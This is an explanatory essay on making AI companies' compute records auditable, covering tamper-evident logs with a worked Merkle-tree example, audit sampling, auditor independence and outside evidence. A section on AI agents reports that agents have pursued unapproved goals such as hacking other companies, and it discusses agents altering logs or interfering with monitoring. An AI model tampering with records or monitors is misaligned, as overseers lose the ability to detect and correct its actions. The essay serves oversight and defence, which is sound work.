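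Citing unnamed people familiar with the team, *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never fulfilled the commitment and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly when he resigned that month that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team at about the same time, less than a year into the planned four years. The reporting gives no precise total for the compute the team received, and OpenAI is not known to have published an account of the hours, so outsiders cannot calculate how far short it fell on any of the three readings of the commitment.

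## Making the logs hard to alter

Checking a promise like OpenAI's would mean reading records that the company wrote years earlier. Most reviewers work after the fact. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's assessment of an August document, was published in October and was based only on that document. A later reviewer with access to the logs would also need to know that nobody had changed them since August.

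A company may have a motive to alter its log by the time someone asks to see it, because it already knows which answer it would prefer. The invented company's updated model took 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU threshold. If somebody changed the entry for reinforcement learning from 2.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁴, the total would fall to 9.5 × 10²⁴, below the threshold, and the log would look normal. A tamper-evident log lets an outsider detect such an edit, though it does not prevent one.

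### Hashes and chains

A cryptographic hash function computes the fingerprints that identify models and datasets in a lineage record. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte code, called a hash, whatever the file's size. Nobody should be able to construct a second file with the same hash.

Storing a hash beside each entry gives little protection, because anyone who can change the entry can update its hash too. In a hash chain, each hash also covers the one before it, so changing entry 3 changes its hash and every later hash in the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that hash chains protect entries written before a break-in. An intruder could still recalculate the whole chain, but its last hash would no longer match a copy kept elsewhere.

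Hash chains are slow to check. To confirm that an early entry belongs to a log of a million entries, an auditor has to recalculate nearly a million hashes.

### A Merkle tree worked by hand

A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter by combining the hashes in pairs. Real hashes are too long to calculate on paper, so here is a toy rule that turns two numbers into one: multiply the first by 7 and the second by 11, add the results and keep the last two digits. To hash an entry, apply the rule to its job number and its compute in units of 10²³ FLOP. These are the four jobs behind the invented company's model:

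| Job | Compute | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Data generation | 10 | 7 × 1 + 11 × 10 = 117 | 17 |
| 2. Pretraining | 60 | 7 × 2 + 11 × 60 = 674 | 74 |
| 3. Reinforcement learning | 25 | 7 × 3 + 11 × 25 = 296 | 96 |
| 4. Later fine-tune | 10 | 7 × 4 + 11 × 10 = 138 | 38 |

The same rule combines 17 and 74 into 33, and 96 and 38 into 90. It then combines 33 and 90 into 21, which is the root of the tree and the fingerprint of the whole log.

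```
            21
          /    \
        33      90
       /  \    /  \
      17  74  96  38
Job    1   2   3   4
```

If someone changes the recorded compute for job 3 from 25 to 15, its hash changes from 96 to 86, the hash above it from 90 to 20, and the root from 21 to 51. An auditor who wrote down the original root, 21, will know that someone has altered the log.

The auditor can also use an inclusion proof to check job 3 without seeing the other entries. The company hands over the entry and two hashes, 38 and 33. The auditor calculates 96 from the entry, combines it with 38 to get 90, and combines 33 with 90 to get 21, which matches.

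Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of four entries needs two hashes. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier design with a 3-kilobyte proof for a log of 80 million events.

A forger could beat the toy rule quickly because it has only 100 possible results, whereas SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶. Even with SHA-256, someone who received a neighbouring entry's hash as part of a proof could work out that entry's contents by hashing likely values until one matched, because job records follow a predictable format. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

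Hashing takes little time. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes software for small devices that processes more than 130,000 entries a second. At that rate, processing one entry for each of the four million jobs that Meta's two clusters ran in 11 months would take about half a minute, and one for each of a billion customer requests about two hours. It is harder to ensure that the system never loses a confirmed entry in a crash. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents and measures a logging system designed around that problem, which records individual policy decisions.

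### Proving that a newer log extends an older one

A live registry grows every day, so its root keeps changing even if everyone is honest. The auditor needs to know that today's log contains yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order, with any new entries at the end.

Suppose the company adds three more jobs, whose combined hash is 63. The new root is the last two digits of 7 × 21 + 11 × 63 = 840, or 40. The company gives the auditor the 63 and the new root. The auditor combines yesterday's 21 with 63, gets 40, and knows that the first four entries are unchanged. If the company had secretly made the cut to job 3, the left half of the tree would have the hash 51 and the new root would be 50, which would not match the auditor's 40.

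This consistency proof takes one hash because four entries fill their half of the tree exactly. Other sizes need more, but *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives an upper limit that works out to 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, for a log of a million entries.

### The precedent on the web

Certificate Transparency, the system that Laurie and colleagues specify, already uses these proofs in logs that cover billions of certificates. When a browser opens a bank's website, it checks a certificate in which a certificate authority vouches that the site is the bank's. If an authority issues such a certificate to the wrong party, by mistake or after a break-in, an impostor can pose as the bank. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit their certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees, and banks can watch those logs for certificates they never requested.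 This makes it likely that somebody will notice a bad certificate, though it does not prevent one from being issued. Version 2.0 of the specification is formally experimental, but it draws on experience with an earlier version.

Laurie and colleagues intend for browsers to eventually reject any certificate missing from the logs, which would force authorities to log every certificate they issue. An AI company could similarly set its scheduler to run a job only after the log has confirmed an entry for it. This would catch forgotten entries, but not jobs that bypass the scheduler.

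The comparison doesn't extend to monitoring, because a bank knows which certificates it asked for, but nobody outside an AI company knows which jobs to expect. An outsider reading the registry would therefore have no particular reason to notice a missing job.

A dishonest operator can also keep two versions of a log and show them to different people. Each version would pass every test on its own. Laurie and colleagues leave this problem to other work and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. An AI company could cheat this way by giving its auditor one fingerprint and a regulator another. The auditor and regulator would find out only by comparing fingerprints.

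### Lodging a daily fingerprint

The proofs don't help if the company holds the only copy of the old roots. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* warns that an operator could then recalculate the whole tree around a false entry, and nobody could detect it. The company therefore needs to send each day's root to someone it does not control.

For example, the logging software could calculate the root at midnight, add the time and the number of entries, sign the result and send it to a recipient, who cannot work out from the root which jobs ran or how large they were. Months later, an auditor with access to the full log can recalculate the root for that date and compare it with the recipient's copy. If they match, nobody has changed the entries since that midnight. Somebody could still have changed an entry earlier the same day, so a company that wants to shorten this period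 can send a root every hour.

The recipient learns how many entries the log contains, and so roughly how many jobs the company ran that day. A company that considers this sensitive can send its fingerprints confidentially, but it should send them to more than one recipient so that the recipients can compare them. It should also send a fingerprint on days with no new entries, as Laurie and colleagues require of certificate logs. Otherwise, the company could miss a day and claim that there were no new entries to report.

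The recipient of a log's fingerprints should have no stake in what the log shows. Amazon's cloud service produces fingerprints of its own activity logs, but *Agent Flight Recorder* objects that relying on them means trusting Amazon, which doesn't help when Amazon is a party to the dispute. An AI company that rents Amazon's chips could reasonably use those fingerprints to support its own records, but not to settle a dispute with Amazon over how many hours the company used.

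A company that signs the fingerprint cannot later deny sending it, provided the recipient can be sure the signature is the company's. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* argues that signatures in general mean little without established identities and a public record that others can monitor.

In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a standard architecture for outside services of this kind, called SCITT. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, compare its central step to notarisation. An organisation submits a signed statement, and the service checks the signature, adds the statement to a record that nobody can rewrite unnoticed, and returns a receipt. If the content is sensitive, the organisation can submit a hash of it instead.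 The document's examples all concern software supply chains, but the service could also record a registry's daily root, because it does not need to interpret the content.

Other parts of SCITT were unfinished in late November 2026, according to the working group's document list, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. The standard interface to these services was with the editors, and the IETF's steering group was due to consider one receipt format on 17 December. The list also included 39 related documents that the working group had not adopted. Many were proposals for recording what AI agents do, and none of the 39 titles mentions training jobs or chip-hours. A company can start lodging fingerprints before this work is finished, but it will have to design its own format for job entries.

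### False entries and missing ones

These methods reveal changes made to an entry after the company has lodged a fingerprint covering it. They cannot reveal an entry that was false when the company wrote it, or a job that never had an entry. Every proof would still pass if the company had recorded the false figure of 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning on the day the job finished, or if Cluster B had never sent its records to the log. Finding these faults takes evidence from outside the log, such as hardware-signed receipts.

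Birkholz and colleagues accept the same limit for SCITT, which they say "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers" but makes them accountable. This is still useful because a company that wants to understate a model's compute has to falsify the entry when the job runs, probably before it knows which jobs will take the model over a threshold. If an invoice later contradicts the entry, the company cannot change the entry to match without detection.

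### Who can write, correct and delete

Someone who can both run jobs and edit the log can hide their own work. Separating those powers means that they would need an accomplice. One possible division is:

| Group | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and their agents | Submit jobs | Write directly to the log |
| Log team | Run the log; add corrections | Submit research jobs; delete entries alone |
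| Security team | Hold the signing key; approve deletions | Edit entries |
| Outside recipient | Keep the daily fingerprints | See the entries |

The team that keeps the usage log should not report to the head of research, whose compute totals it records. The team should also copy each scheduler event into the log immediately, because administrators can edit the scheduler's own database.

The log team should correct honest mistakes by adding a new entry, never by overwriting the original. Suppose the company recorded 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning because somebody forgot to count the compute used to generate the attempts. The new entry would point to the old one, give the correct figure of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and record who made the change, when, and why. An auditor can then look for patterns worth questioning, such as forty corrections in the week before a risk report that all lower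 the total.

The log should also contain the rules used to calculate the totals. SCITT requires a service to register its admission rules in the same record as the statements it admits. An AI company could likewise log its chip weights and its definition of safety research. Otherwise, it could cut its reported capacity by a tenth without altering any entry, by changing Cluster B's weight from 2.5 to 2.0.

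How long to keep a record depends on what kind it is. The US standards agency NIST has had general guidance on storing and retaining logs since 2006, but AI companies have an unusual reason to keep job records for a long time, because a base model's entry matters for as long as anyone uses a model descended from it. A sensible minimum would be to keep the entry until the last of those models is retired, and then for whatever period the law allows for an investigation. Storage is not an obstacle, since four million job entries at two kilobytes each would take up eight gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

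Telemetry is much bulkier. One reading a second from each of the invented company's 70,000 chips comes to about six billion readings a day for every counter. The company could keep these readings for a few months and hourly averages for years. It should usually delete customers' transcripts sooner, to protect their privacy. Deleting a transcript does not break the tree as long as its hash remains, but an auditor cannot learn from the hash alone what the transcript contained. The log should therefore record each deletion and the policy that allowed it.

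Rented clusters need a closing procedure. The contract for Cluster B ends in December 2028, and the provider may wipe the machines soon afterwards. Before then, the company should copy the cluster's records and lodge a final fingerprint, as operators of certificate logs do when they shut down a log. An auditor could then detect any job added to the cluster's history afterwards.

### AI agents and the recording systems

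AI agents might also alter records. Writing for METR, Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that companies should treat the systems that record and display AI activity as security-critical infrastructure. In recent incidents, agents pursued goals that their supervisors would not have approved, such as hacking other companies, but left plenty of evidence in logs and other records. Rein cites a case at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. That kind of response works only while agents cannot interfere with the monitoring.

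Rein mainly focuses on catching misbehaviour, but the argument also applies to a compute registry, since agents launch jobs and write code that runs on the same clusters. The logging system should run on separate machines that agents' accounts cannot reach. Rein also wants companies to treat anything an agent writes as untrusted. In a registry, that includes an agent's description of what its job was for.

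The software that displays the log also needs protection, because a Merkle tree secures only the stored entries. An auditor who relies on the company's dashboard could see a false entry even though the log still holds the true one. Certificate Transparency tells users to check an inclusion proof for every record they rely on. An auditor of a compute registry should run the same check on the original entries, using a computer that the company does not control.

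## Auditing the record from inside the company

A protected log can still contain false entries, so an auditor has to test it against what the company did. Lifland argued in November 2026 that the auditor must check both that the recorded compute went to the purposes the company claims and that the company has no compute outside the auditor's view. A company that got past either check could break almost any limit on AI development.

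If companies needed approval before large training runs, for example, a company could record an unapproved run as serving customers, or do it on an undeclared cluster. A rule that staff must monitor every AI agent has the same weakness, because staff could leave the monitors off on chips that nobody inspects. Lifland adds that a rule requiring safeguards needs some restriction for companies that lack them, such as a halt to large training runs, and somebody then has to confirm that the runs stopped. The main exception is an order to switch off all the chips.

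The argument is weaker for a simple delay on the largest training runs. Such a run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, so an auditor might find it without sorting every job by purpose. Lifland replies that better training methods would accumulate during the delay, and the company could apply them all at once in its next approved run. Slowing the research behind those methods means limiting experiments, which are smaller and far more numerous, so the auditor would need the full breakdown by purpose.

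Finding hidden compute mostly takes evidence from suppliers and sensors. An auditor can do the other check inside the company, starting from the registry.

### Fixing the claim and freezing the log

The auditor first needs a claim that could turn out to be false. "Most of our compute goes to research" is too vague because it doesn't specify the period or the chips, or define research. The company with Clusters A and B could instead claim that capabilities research used no more than 60% of the H100-equivalent hours across both clusters in November, counting idle time in the total and classifying doubtful jobs under the narrow rule.

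Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, recommends building whole assessments this way. In its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the developer states a safety claim and outside evaluators try to verify or falsify it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra doubts that the field is ready, because companies seldom make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly check. She is probably right about the risk of losing control of AI, which nobody has a settled way to measure. But a claim about compute is much easier to test because it is mostly a sum of hours.

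But a company that writes its own claim can choose an easy one. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to be able to set the criteria themselves rather than only validate those the company preselected. For compute, the auditor could have the right to reject a claim or add another before seeing any totals.

The company then freezes the log for the period, along with the job labels, chip weights and classification rules. The auditor checks the log against the fingerprint held by the outside recipient. After the freeze, the company can fix mistakes only by adding corrections.

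The auditor should choose which jobs to inspect only after the freeze. Otherwise the company could tidy up the records of only those jobs. Staff may also suspect the auditor of picking jobs to embarrass them, so both sides could agree to base the selection on a number that neither controls, such as the result of a later public lottery.

### Reconciling the hours

Reconciliation means checking that logged work and idle time add up to the chips' capacity. The two clusters could have supplied 72 million H100-equivalent hours in the 30-day month. If the company logged 66 million hours of jobs and 5 million idle hours, 1 million hours would be unexplained.

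The gap is only 1.4% of capacity, but it equals the output of about 1,400 H100s running all month. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform:

10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If the same gap appeared every month, it would reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold, in about seven months.

This does not mean that the company secretly trained a model. The pattern of missing hours is more informative than their total. If every chip is missing about 20 minutes a day, the likely cause is a fault in the logging software, and it would be hard to train a large model in such short intervals. If 1,400 H100-equivalents in one corner of Cluster B have no records for the whole month, the auditor should check their telemetry to find out what they were doing. The auditor can reclassify any hours when the chips were quiet as idle time, but the company has to produce records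 of the jobs that ran when they were busy.

The auditor should also reconcile each cluster separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The same totals could come from these records:

| Millions of H100-equivalent hours | Cluster A | Cluster B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 36 | 36 | 72 |
| Logged jobs | 34 | 32 | 66 |
| Idle time | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Unexplained | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

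Cluster A has half a million more hours on record than its chips could have supplied, perhaps because the company counted some restarted jobs twice. The surplus hides part of Cluster B's shortfall, which is really 1.5 million hours. Reconciling each day's hours as well would reveal errors that cancel out over the month.

A gap of exactly zero should make an auditor suspicious. Real clusters lose readings and have faulty clocks, so a perfect match may mean that somebody calculated idle time by subtracting the logged jobs from capacity, which makes the totals balance whatever the chips were doing. The company needs to measure idle time separately, and the auditor should test that measurement. If a tenth of the 5 million idle hours were actually real work, there would be another 500,000 hours to explain.

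### How many jobs to inspect

The hours can balance even when jobs are mislabeled, so the auditor also has to inspect individual jobs. There are usually too many to read them all. Dean and Larsen propose that each disclosure describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects, chosen in proportion to their compute.

To draw such a sample, the auditor can pick 30 chip-hours at random from all those in a category and select the project that used each one. A project that used 300,000 hours is then 300 times as likely to come up as one that used 1,000. The company gains nothing by splitting mislabelled work into many small projects, because each mislabelled hour is still as likely to be picked.

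Suppose 2% of the compute in the category has the wrong label. Each draw has a 98% chance of missing it, so 30 independent draws have a 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, chance of all missing it and a 45% chance of catching at least one case. To have a 95% chance of catching one, the auditor needs 149 draws, the smallest number for which 0.98ⁿ falls below 5%.

| Share of compute mislabelled | Chance that 30 draws catch a case | Draws for a 95% chance |
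|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 299 |
| 2% | 45% | 149 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
| 10% | 96% | 29 |

A clean sample of 30 is therefore weak evidence, because the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that less than about 10% of the compute was mislabelled. Repeated sampling gives stronger evidence. At one disclosure every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen suggest, five disclosures provide 150 draws, so a company that kept mislabelling 2% of the compute would probably be caught within ten weeks.

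All these figures assume that an inspector who looks at a mislabelled job will recognise it. That assumption is generous for doubtful jobs like the code monitor. If inspectors recognise only half of the mislabelled jobs they see, a 2% mislabelling rate is as hard to catch as a 1% rate would be with perfect inspectors, and the auditor needs 299 draws. An auditor can estimate the recognition rate by slipping in test jobs whose correct labels are already known.

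Dean and Larsen would sample only non-capabilities projects. That makes sense if the main worry is capabilities research disguised as safety research. In their example, the category they sample is 4% of all compute, so 2% of it is less than a thousandth of the company's total. But their sample would miss capabilities research that the company had filed under customer service. The auditor should draw a separate sample from every category that the company has a reason to inflate. Most of those inspections can stay private. Thirty published descriptions would give readers a fair idea of what the company calls safety research, and the auditor could inspect another 119 and publish only the results.

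### Inspecting the work and asking about it

For each job in the sample, the auditor reads the launch command, the code and the list of datasets, then looks at the output and at what later jobs did with it. For example, the invented company might have applied the safety research label to the job that trained its model to find sabotage in code. The auditor would then search the lineage records for any reinforcement learning job that used the model as a grader. If there was one, the label would be wrong under the narrow rule, even if the safety team did not know about it.

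The code on file may not be the code that ran. For a few large jobs, the auditor can ask the company to restart from a saved checkpoint and rerun a short stretch with the recorded code and data. If the result is close to the next saved checkpoint, the company probably used that code and data in the original run.

Records often fail to explain why somebody ran a job. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* He is too pessimistic about compute records, since a computer can add up a million job entries in moments, but he has a fair point about the labels companies give jobs. An auditor could ask a researcher to explain a job before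 revealing how the company classified it, and see whether the two accounts agree.

The auditor, not the company, should choose whom to interview. Managers can explain the official categories, but the engineers who repair machines and run the scheduler are more likely to know about chips that never appear in the log. The remaining risks that Dean and Larsen list include conspiracies that a company's own leaders don't know about. An auditor who spoke only to leaders would be unlikely to uncover one.

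### Reporting what remains unexplained

The audit will leave some questions open. Dean and Larsen want each disclosure to include possible mistakes, the discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimate of the error rate. In the example, the auditor should report the unexplained hours in Cluster B with their dates. Adding them to idle time would make the table neater but hide the most important finding.

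The report should also state the conditions under which its conclusions hold. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. The findings of a compute audit could lapse when the company opens a third cluster or changes its scheduler.

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even then. This figure is best read as a design target, because it rests on their reasoning about how well those measures would work against the loopholes they identified, and nobody has measured it in a real audit.

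An error of six percentage points would be tolerable for some purposes. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company slows down by cutting capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%, and an error of that size could not hide a failure to make most of that cut. The error matters more under the 15% cap they also consider, since a company that reported 15% might actually be using 21%.

6% is far too much for a claim about a single model. In the invented company, it comes to 4.3 million hours a month, or about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to pass the EU threshold in less than two months. An audit could therefore confirm that a company was slowing down and still miss a model of that size.

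### Who should do the audit

Four kinds of reviewer could carry out these steps, and they differ in what they can see and whom they answer to.

| Reviewer | Answers to | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | The company's board | Permanent access to the original records | Its members work for the company |
| Hired auditor | Its own firm and the client | Outside reputation and established methods | The client pays and can hire someone else |
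| Embedded evaluator | A separate organisation | Sees daily work and can follow up | May become too friendly with staff |
| Government inspector | The state | Can compel answers and punish false ones | May lack experts and face political pressure |

A company can begin with internal audit, which most large listed firms already have. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares an in-house team, a fully outsourced one and a mixture in which an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues favour the mixture because the company can keep the most sensitive material with its own staff while outsiders add credibility. An internal team could reconcile the hours every month and fix ordinary mistakes long before an outside auditor arrived. Dean and Larsen expect companies to do more internal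 auditing once false disclosures carry legal penalties, because the chief executive and the board will want to be sure the company's disclosures are true.

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, which would make qualified people very hard to find. Much of a compute audit is less demanding. Gomez and colleagues group logging and access controls under "system-level" audits, where ordinary IT auditing skills transfer well. An experienced systems auditor could check the clusters and reconcile the hours, leaving AI researchers to judge the doubtful labels.

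Outsiders will still want a reviewer who does not work for the company. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets minimum requirements for independence. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, should have no other significant business with them, and should not make any payment depend on the findings. The evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose the terms of their access. A consultancy that also earns large fees for installing the company's models would fail the second condition, even if its auditors were honest.

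Embedded evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as its staff. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that this allows deeper and more flexible assessments, with tighter security than sending material outside the company. They want the work to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate urgent problems. They would start with the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment. They do not list compute records, but an evaluator would soon need them to confirm that monitors covered every agent.

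Long stays can make auditors less critical. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". This objection is serious for judgments about a company's culture or safety, but less so for reconciliation, because a second person can repeat the calculation. The embedded evaluators could gather the evidence, and colleagues who never visit the company could check their totals and some of their labels.

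Only governments could force a reluctant company to answer. Brundage and colleagues still prefer private auditors for most of the work, so that the system doesn't depend entirely on governments having enough expertise and speed. They would add an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees financial auditors. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Politics is already affecting the choice of evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some of them for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. A company could answer some of this criticism by using several organisations with different backers and publishing their disagreements, which the open letter also recommends.

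### Levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, an auditor relies more on what the company provides. AAL-1 represents the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on company statements and a review of the whole organisation. They want the leading companies to reach it soon. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any deception large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically and organisationally feasible.

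The framework that defines the AAL levels includes compute allocation among the information auditors should see, but the levels cover safety and security in general, so applying them to a compute registry takes some interpretation. An auditor who receives only monthly totals and a presentation would be at about AAL-1. One who draws a sample from the frozen log, reads the code and chooses whom to interview would be closer to AAL-2. An audit of the log alone could not reach AAL-4, because it would leave hidden compute unexamined.

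### What outside reviewers have been allowed to see

The terms of access improved quickly during 2026. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But readers had to take their word for that, and a veto can influence reviewers even if nobody uses it.

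METR's later study of AI research at Anthropic went much further. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, holding about 15 interviews and reviewing internal data. That is a lot of access by the field's standards, but the team was small for a company with more than a million H100-equivalents. Checking 149 jobs in three months would take up a good part of the team's time.

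Under the approach to transparency that METR described in October, a company can redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that it did so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was removed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out of the same period of access, also followed these terms. The larger study shows why the right to disclose redactions is an improvement on letting companies redact in secret. Anthropic's redactions in that study were heavy, but METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where evidence is missing, though they still cannot check what it was.

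On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. OpenAI took a smaller step in November, when it signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

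Employee-like access may not be enough for a compute audit, because many employees cannot see the records of every cluster. A contract should list the scheduler logs, telemetry and usage logs for all clusters, and let the auditor query them directly. It should also let the auditor make some visits without notice. If the company schedules every visit and exports every file, the auditor sees the registry only when the company is ready.

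### The White House accord

Many of these arrangements may soon face a deadline. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord on superintelligence with the White House in September 2026, and in December they agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the other dates. Each company must also form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timeline for technical controls by the end of December. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

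The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31. The published list of commitments doesn't specify what the auditors will examine, how much they will see or whether the results will be public, and it doesn't require them to look at compute records. Anthropic describes the original pledge as one to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators", so the kind of reviewer also seems flexible.

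Amazon and Microsoft, which supply much of Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute, are not among the six signatories. An auditor that Anthropic hires under the accord could ask Amazon for records, but the accord does not require Amazon to provide them.

The deadline is still useful because it forces companies to write contracts, in which they can settle most of these questions. The scope of the audit and the auditor's right to publish are much better evidence of whether a company has kept the pledge than the auditor's name.

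### Trade secrets

Anthropic reasonably considers compute and training information commercially sensitive. A competitor with Anthropic's job records could see which ideas the company was testing, how much compute it had committed to each and which ones it had dropped. An auditor who works for several companies could also unintentionally carry ideas between them.

The auditor is also a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that attackers systematically probed its systems in May and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. A full copy of several companies' registries would be far more useful to an attacker than a key for public models.

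The safest arrangement is to keep the log on the company's premises and have the auditor work there. The auditor can check the entries on its own offline computer, so that the company does not control the software used. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Gomez and colleagues list similar options, including clean rooms and limits on how long an auditor has access and how much it can retrieve.

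Redaction is harder to settle. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that the company would keep the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo replied that a company reserving this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

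Compute audits can avoid much of this dispute because their most useful results are numbers that reveal little about methods. The company and the auditor could agree beforehand that the company may keep project names, code and datasets secret, but may not remove the auditor's verdict on the claim, the number of jobs inspected, the number mislabelled or the hours left unexplained. Some companies will object that even total hours help their rivals. They could publish percentages instead, and give the totals to their boards and a regulator in an unredacted report.

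### Privacy

An auditor can complete most of the audit without reading anyone's conversations. Reconciliation needs only the usage data the company already keeps for billing, and checking who owns a sample of accounts can show whether requests labelled as customer service came from real customers.

Sometimes an auditor can tell what a request was for only from its text. An AI system running inside the company could read the conversation and return a category, similar to the AI-produced summaries of sensitive material that Brundage and colleagues propose. The auditor would need to test that system on examples with known answers and include its mistakes in the reported error. The company keeps no text for customers with zero data retention, so the auditor should report how much compute those customers use.

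Staff have privacy interests too. A complete job log shows who was working at three in the morning and whose experiments failed. The auditor can use codes instead of names until it needs to interview someone, and the company should promise not to use the audit to judge individual performance. Researchers are less likely to admit that a project is mislabeled if they fear that honesty will count against them.

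### Who pays

The company usually pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and use standard terms, so that a company cannot shop around for the most accommodating auditor. They also recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and urge work on other ways to pay auditors.

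METR avoids part of the problem by taking no payment from Anthropic for its study. Anthropic did supply free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. The tokens are a much smaller favour than a fee, but if METR used them on Anthropic's own models, it was analysing the company's data with the company's product. An auditor in that position can repeat a sample of the analysis with another developer's model.

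Donations are unlikely to pay for continuous audits of every frontier company. In the long term, it would be better for each company to pay into a common fund in proportion to its compute, and for an independent body to assign the auditors. Companies would still pay for the audits, but none could dismiss an auditor for finding unrecorded compute. Until such a fund exists, a company can sign a contract of several years with its auditor, pay a fixed fee whatever the findings, and give its board committee, not its managers, the power to end the contract.

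## Checking the record against outside evidence

An auditor can reconcile every hour in the registry and still miss a cluster that the company never listed. The company can also hide work on a listed cluster by running a job outside the scheduler, so that the log shows the chips as idle. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems, because evidence that solves one may not help with the other. For example, sales records can reveal an unlisted cluster but not what a listed one did. A company hiding work would choose whichever method was less likely to be detected, so the two checks together are only about as strong as the weaker one.

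Outside evidence varies in how much it depends on the company. The supplier keeps its own copy of an invoice, but a receipt signed by a chip comes from hardware the company may hold.

### Invoices and chip sales

An auditor can ask chip suppliers how many chips they delivered and where, then compare the answers with the cluster entries. Suppose suppliers delivered 54,000 H100s to the invented company with Clusters A and B, but its registry lists only the 50,000 in Cluster A. The other 4,000 could provide 2.9 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At 40% utilisation, that is about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month, enough to pass the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in two and a half months. The company may have stored or sold the chips, but it should be able to produce either the chips or records of the sale.

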